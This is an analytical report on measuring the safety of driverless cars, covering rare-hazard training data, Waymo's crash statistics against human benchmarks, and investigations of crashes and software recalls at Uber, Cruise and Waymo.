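Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, found further signs that examples of road works are valuable. Their dataset has 20,000 clips of difficult driving from the self-driving company Motional, recorded in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. When they limited road works to 20% of the training clips, their best model's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1 out of 100. The limit also reduced the total training data, so they could not tell how much of the drop came from losing road works clips.

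### Vision-language models and generated scenes

People can learn to drive in fewer than 100 hours because they already know a lot about the world. Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, might supply some of that knowledge to cars. Such a model may have learned what a funeral procession is even if its training data included no driving footage of one. If so, one model could cover many of car B's hazards without a separate fix for each.

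So far, models have done much better at answering questions about difficult driving scenes than at predicting how objects in them will move. Huang and colleagues gave general-purpose models multiple-choice questions about what to do in such scenes, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% correctly. When asked to predict how objects would move over the next five seconds, it never came within an average of one metre. Training on the dataset raised the score of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 45% to 74% on the driving questions, but its predictions of movement were within a metre only 0.2% of the time.

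Training on explanations improved driving plans. Huang and colleagues built a vision-language driving model, which outputs a path as well as text. It scored 65.0 when trained only on paths, and 73.1 when also trained on where things were, why the driver acted and what else could have happened. Making a version of the model write out its reasoning while driving did not raise the score and increased the time per decision from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 46 metres in 1.7 seconds.

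All these planning scores come from open-loop tests, in which other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does. These tests cannot show whether the car would recover from a small mistake or make it worse. Half of the weight in the final part of the score is also for matching the recorded human's driving, so a safe but different choice loses points.

Developers can also train a "world model" on recorded driving and use it to generate possible examples of rare situations, such as the same junction in snow or with a child in the road. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, warn that these models can drift from reality over long sequences and invent things, and that more realistic images do not necessarily lead to safer driving. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but not to be enough, because the generator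 is a statistical model of the data it has seen.

Both techniques probably help with rare situations in which familiar things appear in unfamiliar arrangements. The evidence that they help with new kinds of hazards is much weaker, because researchers can only test a model on scenes that somebody has recorded or imagined.

### Hazards nobody has thought of

Accelerated simulation has the same limit. It can make a rare event common, but only if the event is possible in the simulator. If the designers never included a flooded underpass, the simulated car will never meet one, and the estimated risk from flooded underpasses will be zero. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that industry safety standards have a similar gap, because they concentrate on reducing the risk from hazards that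 engineers have specifically identified.

Unforeseen hazards may also affect many cars at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of a clock change, a blizzard and Halloween, when many pedestrians look unlike those in the training data. A simulator that tests one car at a time would miss effects such as hundreds of cars needing remote assistance in the same few minutes.

Road records can at least indicate how much remains undiscovered. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. After 271.3 million miles, car B's fleet would have had about 2,700 dangerous encounters, and about 2,070 kinds of hazard would have appeared exactly once. The method therefore gives a 76%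 chance that the next encounter will be with a new kind of hazard, which is correct for car B. For a real fleet, the estimate would depend on how engineers sorted incidents into kinds and whether they noticed the near misses.

Engineers can also look for weaknesses without first listing the hazards. Koopman's Hologram tool adds modest noise to recorded video and checks whether the perception software then misses objects it had detected. It needs no human labels, so it can search ordinary footage for people the software only just recognises. Koopman's team found that one early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor construction zones.

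## The crash records of driverless fleets

A fleet's crash record has a clear advantage over simulation because it includes the hazards nobody thought of, as often as they really occur. Waymo has by far the largest public record because it publishes both its driverless mileage and its crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, though both figures depend on choices about what to count.

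### Which crashes count

Companies that run automated cars in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own reports and keeps those with no human driver in the car. It then excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was properly parked. Police databases do not count such vehicles as crashed either, so the figures for human drivers leave out the same events.

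Leaving out crashes in which nothing touches the driverless car can matter. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, describes an October 2025 case in which a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco. The Waymo stopped in the right lane just past an on-ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count against it even if it had happened on a city street. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it hides a real difference if driverless cars stop in awkward places more often than people do.

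Waymo sorts the remaining crashes by outcome, regardless of fault. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone involved reportedly suffered an injury, however minor. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash as serious only if an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo lists the case as "unknown".

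### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and then makes two corrections.

One adjustment to the human benchmark is for location. Suppose people in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does three-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 4.4, which is how often people would crash if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo makes this adjustment for small squares of the map and publishes the counts for each one. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are higher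 late at night, so if its taxis do more night driving than people do, the benchmark is too low.

The other correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the true human rate should be the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 47% higher. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates of serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes. Some of those crashes probably go unreported too, which would make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

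### Three serious crashes against 58

Waymo reports 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 0.21 for human drivers. The first figure is too heavily rounded to calculate the number of crashes, but Waymo also states that its cars had 55 fewer than expected, a reduction of 94.8%. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars had three. Based on the rates for each city, two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

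With only three serious crashes, the estimated reduction is uncertain. A fleet that averaged 8.8 over this distance would have a 2.5% chance of having three or fewer, and one that averaged 0.6 would have a 2.5% chance of having three or more. These averages are the ends of the 95% confidence interval and correspond to reductions of 85% and 99% compared with 58. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so random variation in their crash count adds almost nothing to the uncertainty.

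The interval accounts only for chance, not for missing cases. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) gives Waymo's reported reduction as 92% after 170 million miles. At 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 36 over that distance, so Waymo must already have had about three. The count apparently did not rise over the next 100 million miles, when human drivers would have had another 21. That may be a real improvement, or some police reports may still be outstanding.

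*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) identifies four Waymo crashes in federal data between June 2025 and July 2026 that the company, not the police, labelled "serious" with hospitalisation. These allow only a rough check, but even if all four belonged in Waymo's count, the total would be seven crashes, still 88% below the comparison figure of 58.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

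The table shows injury crashes through June 2026, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
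| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types, including some not listed | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Without them, the reduction would be 89%.

A car can avoid running into the one ahead, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Waymo's table does not separate the two cases, but IIHS researchers did so for an earlier period. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo only 40% less often than into the back of a human-driven car. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just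 includes no difference.

Driverless cars are probably sometimes hit from behind because they brake when a person would not. In one crash that Understanding AI describes, a Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. But if needless braking were a large problem overall, other drivers should hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven ones, and the IIHS data show no sign of that.

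The newsletter reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, each serious enough to injure somebody or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in another 12, somebody ran into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo. The other four were harder to judge. In one, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour but still hit a child near a school. In another, a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

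Most of the accounts came from Waymo, which has an interest in how its crashes are described, but it is hard to give a misleading account of a crash in which the car was stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an earlier review of 45 crashes, identified a mechanical failure as the crash most clearly Waymo's fault. The front left wheel came off a taxi in Austin, and the passenger suffered a minor injury.

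### The IIHS count

IIHS got its figure of 68% fewer crashes by excluding minor crashes from the robotaxi total, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the total for human drivers.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents. They removed 239 in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened (for example, a parking gate's arm came down on a car), and two more that had no usable description. Of the remaining 736, they classified 80 as police-reportable and 79 as "maybe", and counted both groups to be cautious. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these 159 crashes.

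The result depends heavily on this judgement:

| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |
| Also "maybe", as IIHS counted | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Every crash among the 736 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |

Many of the incidents in the last row were very minor. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions through June 2026, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

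Teoh and colleagues checked the federal data for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes reached the police. But the third group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. Police may well respond to minor robotaxi crashes that they would not attend if the car were an ordinary one, so the check does not settle whether the method overstates the number.

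### Why the city figures disagree

In San Francisco, IIHS found an injury crash rate 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports one 90% lower. In Austin, IIHS found a rate about 4% higher than the human one, while Waymo reports one 84% lower. The IIHS columns below cover 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's cover all its driverless miles through June 2026. The last two columns give each source's estimate of injury crashes per million miles for human drivers.

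| Area | All crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Human injury rate (IIHS) | Human injury rate (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −81% | −71% | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | −35% | −75% | −90% | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −78% | −65% | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| Austin | +4% | No Waymo crashes | −84% | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| All areas (Waymo's total adds Atlanta) | −68% | −81% | −82% | 1.49 | 3.77 |

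Austin's result is the easiest to explain because there was so little data. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there and had two crashes, so its true crash rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers is about 1.45 times the IIHS rate, roughly what the correction for unreported crashes would produce by itself. In San Francisco it is more than five times the IIHS rate, probably mostly because the two rates cover different areas. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its taxis drive, which were mostly in the city itself.

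Waymo's benchmark more closely matches the driving its taxis did, but it also favours the company. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 47% lower than the IIHS human rate, or 64% lower after correcting for unreported crashes. Its cars are safer by either benchmark, but the 90% figure depends on the location adjustment.

Police practice may also explain part of the 35%. More than half of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles, which has the same reporting threshold. Police around San Francisco probably record fewer minor crashes, which lowers the human rate and makes Waymo look worse by comparison. The figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 25 crashes, and the 95% interval runs from 4% to 58% fewer.

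For injury crashes in all areas together, the two methods find almost the same reduction, 81% and 82%. This agreement is the best evidence that the reduction is real and large, but it is partly luck, because the human and Waymo rates each differ by a factor of 2.5 between the methods. The two results are also not fully independent, since IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage figures.

### Insurance claims

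Insurance claims provide a third measure. They do not depend on whether anybody called the police, and a liability claim usually means someone thinks the insured car was responsible. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, has worked with Waymo on two such comparisons. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers over the first 3.8 million miles, and no bodily injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, they had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

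The second comparison also addresses the common objection that Waymo's cars are fairly new and have modern safety equipment, while the average American car is old. Compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 20% fewer bodily injury claims than the average car, so newness can explain only a little of Waymo's advantage. A comparison made today would need newer models, since a car from 2018 is now eight years old.

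Insurance claims also have weaknesses as evidence. Some take years to settle, and people may behave differently when the other party is a large company. Waymo also helped write both studies.

### Fatal crashes

Reyes, a Texas injury lawyer, lists three fatal crashes that involved a driverless Waymo through August 2026. (An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but a safety driver was at the wheel.)

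On 19 January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo blamed a human driver, according to NBC Bay Area. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous incident tracker, reports that the car was travelling at about 95 miles per hour and that police arrested its driver for vehicular manslaughter.

On 14 September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the left rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to 8 miles per hour to turn into a parking lot. A second car then hit the rider, who died. Police later identified the second car's driver in connection with a hit-and-run charge, which does not explain why the motorcyclist hit the Waymo.

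The third was the death in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo reported that its car detected the man, slowed, and was traveling at about 5 miles per hour when they made contact. Police have given only a preliminary account.

Nobody has shown that a Waymo caused any of these deaths, but Reyes stresses that the records are not a final finding of fault. The number of deaths could also rise. On 16 November 2026 a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction in Phoenix, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Local television identified that person as the driver of the speeding car.

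The San Francisco and Tempe deaths are probably two of Waymo's three serious crashes. The third may be a November 2023 crash in San Francisco, described in The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. A driver fleeing the highway patrol ran a red light, hit a Waymo and another car, and then struck two pedestrians. If these are the three, another road user ran into the Waymo in each.

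Waymo's vehicles were involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers on surface streets in the four areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately as Waymo does. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than people would have a 6% chance of two or fewer, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With two such crashes, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate.

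### Objections to the comparison

Waymo collects the data, chooses the method and employs the people who write the studies. The company says that journals have reviewed the method and that anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculations. This answers doubts about the arithmetic better than doubts about the inputs, because outsiders cannot check the mileage and Waymo writes the crash descriptions. But hiding injury crashes would be risky, since the injured people, their lawyers and the police would know about them, and NHTSA can penalise a company for hiding them. The IIHS result, from researchers with no stake in Waymo, also makes a serious error in the company's method less likely.

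The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo defends this choice because it measures what happens when its cars replace driving as it is now. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a fleet with either all drivers or only sober, attentive ones, but warn that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a fleet safe. No one records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Based on the published figures, their injury crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average driver's to match Waymo's.

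The objection that the data cover only some roads is stronger. All of Waymo's comparisons cover surface streets only, although the company was expanding its freeway service until it paused those trips in November 2026. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Human drivers in the IIHS study areas had 22% of their police-reported crashes on interstates and freeways, so the published reductions leave out a substantial part of ordinary driving, where speeds are highest. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This limits how widely the result applies, but it is not a flaw in the comparison itself, because the human figures come from the same cities.

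Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes involved a Waymo car with nobody inside. Of these, 81% injured no one, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. But crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

Empty cars also add traffic. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. Driving empty half the time only roughly doubles the distance. The result is different for passengers who would otherwise have walked or taken a train, because their taxi trips don't replace any car miles.

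Some harm never appears in crash data. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may delay a patient's treatment by several minutes without hitting anything, and a fleet that did this every week could still have an excellent crash rate.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Calculating a crash rate requires both crash counts and mileage, and for companies other than Waymo, one or the other is usually missing. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. From June 2025 to July 2026, Waymo was involved in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file, or 84%. Waymo also drove far more than its US rivals, so that share alone does not show that its cars crash at a higher rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company disclose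 its mileage, and that Waymo supports stronger reporting rules.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported five injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, including those with a safety driver on board. If its cars drove one million miles in that time, their injury crash rate was above the human rate in all of Waymo's areas except San Francisco and Atlanta, but if they drove ten million, it was far below. May Mobility, which runs small services in several US cities, reported two injury crashes. In one, the safety driver had fallen asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, and his hand kept the car from steering, so it hit a fire hydrant.

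Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese driverless fleet, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, which would be enough for a good estimate of its injury rate if its crashes were known. But China's government publishes no crash data for driverless cars, and Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about the cars' failures. Foreign reporters covered a mass stoppage of Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan in April 2026, which seems to have led to several crashes, but a few well-known incidents are not enough to estimate a crash rate.

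Tesla reported two injury crashes from its robotaxi service in July 2025 and none from then until mid-March 2026. It redacts most of the important details in its reports, including the account of what happened, so outsiders cannot classify its crashes the way IIHS classified Waymo's. The Cybercab has been in service only since September 2026, so its record is even shorter.

Tesla's early unsupervised record, 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident, is too short to show that its cars are safer than people. The table compares it with Waymo's human benchmarks for Austin, where Tesla's service began. The comparison assumes that "notable" covers every event listed, which favors Tesla.

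| Event | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none at the human rate | Miles needed without one, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.25 | 1.2 | 29% | 0.9 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 2.32 | 0.9 | 41% | 1.3 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 0.06 | 94% | 18 million |

A fleet as dangerous as Austin's human drivers would have a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The record rules out only rates above 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate.

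Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised by the end of September 2026. If they had no injury crashes in that distance, the upper bound on their injury crash rate would be about 1.5 per million miles, less than half the human rate in Austin. Tesla could therefore already have enough evidence to claim that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, but others could check this only if Tesla published its mileage and unredacted crash reports. A claim about serious injuries would take about nine times as many miles.

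## Investigations of failures in driverless cars

Investigators examine individual failures to find their causes, which crash rates don't show. They review the car's sensor records, its software's decisions and any video. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, determines probable causes and recommends changes but cannot require them. NHTSA can open a defect investigation and press a company for a safety recall, which for a driverless fleet usually means new software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need there and can restrict or suspend them.

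### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The sensors first detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away.

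| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
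| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from where objects of that type usually go. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past movement and usually treated it as stationary. If it classified an object as a vehicle or bicycle for two readings in a row, it predicted that the object would travel along its lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would keep crossing.

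Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking, because its engineers feared that it would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking for one second to allow time for it to recheck the hazard or for the operator to take over. It did not warn the operator of this delay. Afterwards it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

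In Tempe, that second began 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Local police found that the SUV could brake on that road at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her even if it had braked immediately, but at roughly half the actual impact speed of 39 miles per hour.

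The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

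The operator spent 34% of the car's moving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her last look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's unsafe crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The finding about the operator is fair but incomplete, because Uber had made her the only protection in emergencies where its software limited its response, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

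Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile test loop about 50,000 times, more than half a million miles, without exposing the problem. Their earlier crashes also gave little warning, because another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 recorded incidents. After the woman's death, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

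### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her almost at once and stopped. Then it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's data for Cruise and found that the software had detected the collision but misidentified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a minor collision, because a car that leaves the traffic lane is usually safer than one that blocks it. The plan did not account for a person under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.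 In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

Cruise's handling of the facts hurt the company at least as much as the crash did. Its staff met state, federal and city officials the day after the crash, when many people at the company already knew about the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, the staff meant to let the video show what had happened. Internet trouble probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and the staff did not tell them about the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

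Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, on top of the $1.5 million it had already agreed to pay NHTSA. Outside investigators depend on companies for nearly all the evidence about a driverless car, so an omission like this one weakens other investigations too.

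### School buses and a faulty update

When a US school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature did not cause them to drive past stopped school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car then drove on past the flashing lights.

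The failure was a regression, which is an update that breaks something that used to work. It was hard to catch in advance because the engineers had changed the prediction software, but the failure appeared in a decision about right of way.

Waymo rolled out the release widely in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a news report about another incident. In that incident, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left past the stop arm. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA inferred that similar incidents had very likely already happened.

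Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. About six weeks passed between the first known case and the start of the update, long enough for the fleet to drive some 12 million miles.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo had announced its software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. In one incident in the district's records, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were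 loading and unloading.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

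The Waymo then sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped the car correctly and had apparently flagged the right reason as a possibility. The agent responsible for resolving the doubt then gave the car wrong information, and it drove on, committing a violation. A software update that prioritizes staying stopped over keeping out of the way would not prevent this, because the car was acting on the agent's answer. Waymo would instead have to change when its cars query an agent, what the agent can see, or how much weight a single answer carries.

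Five human drivers also passed the same bus, three of them while the Waymo was stopped and had not yet asked for help. This gives some support to Waymo's main reply, that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. In a 2023 survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, US bus drivers reported enough illegal passes on a single day to imply more than 43 million in a school year. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally.

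Waymo also says that none of the school-bus cases in its recall led to a collision, and that its cars' sensors could still detect children while the cars passed a bus. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Claims Journal, in *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, that he was confident of the company's advantage over human drivers. But in the statement that Michigan Public quoted, he conceded that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

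NHTSA was not satisfied that the repair had worked. On 9 November 2026, it opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said that every car had the new software. The query is still open. NHTSA's hardest task will be to separate incidents in which the original fault remained from those with other causes, such as the wrong answer from Michigan.

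### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks followed a similar course, with more repairs and more relapses.

| Dates in 2026 | Waymo cars entering closed lanes or work zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in Phoenix | Temporary freeway limits and better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway restrictions, a software update and a recall |
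| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents | More work on the software |
| 9 November | Three incidents | California's freeway ban on 11 November, a nationwide pause and another recall |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Near San Francisco, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons but does not say how many of the cars each applied to. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so that a car might enter a closed lane to avoid one. Better cone detection would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

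The recall covered 3,871 automated driving systems and software going back to March 2022, so the fault did not come from a single bad release, as the school-bus fault had. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help cars that had entered a construction zone. The company resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished updating the fleet four days later.

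The new incidents began about three months afterwards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the dates and counts for October and November. These counts probably include the three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass a "traffic break". *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that in a traffic break, highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, often so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

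Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but when he encountered one he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Human drivers who are unfamiliar with traffic breaks can usually work out what the police want. A driverless car that can't work this out is dangerous even if it is good at avoiding collisions, because a crew ahead may be standing in lanes they believe are clear of traffic.

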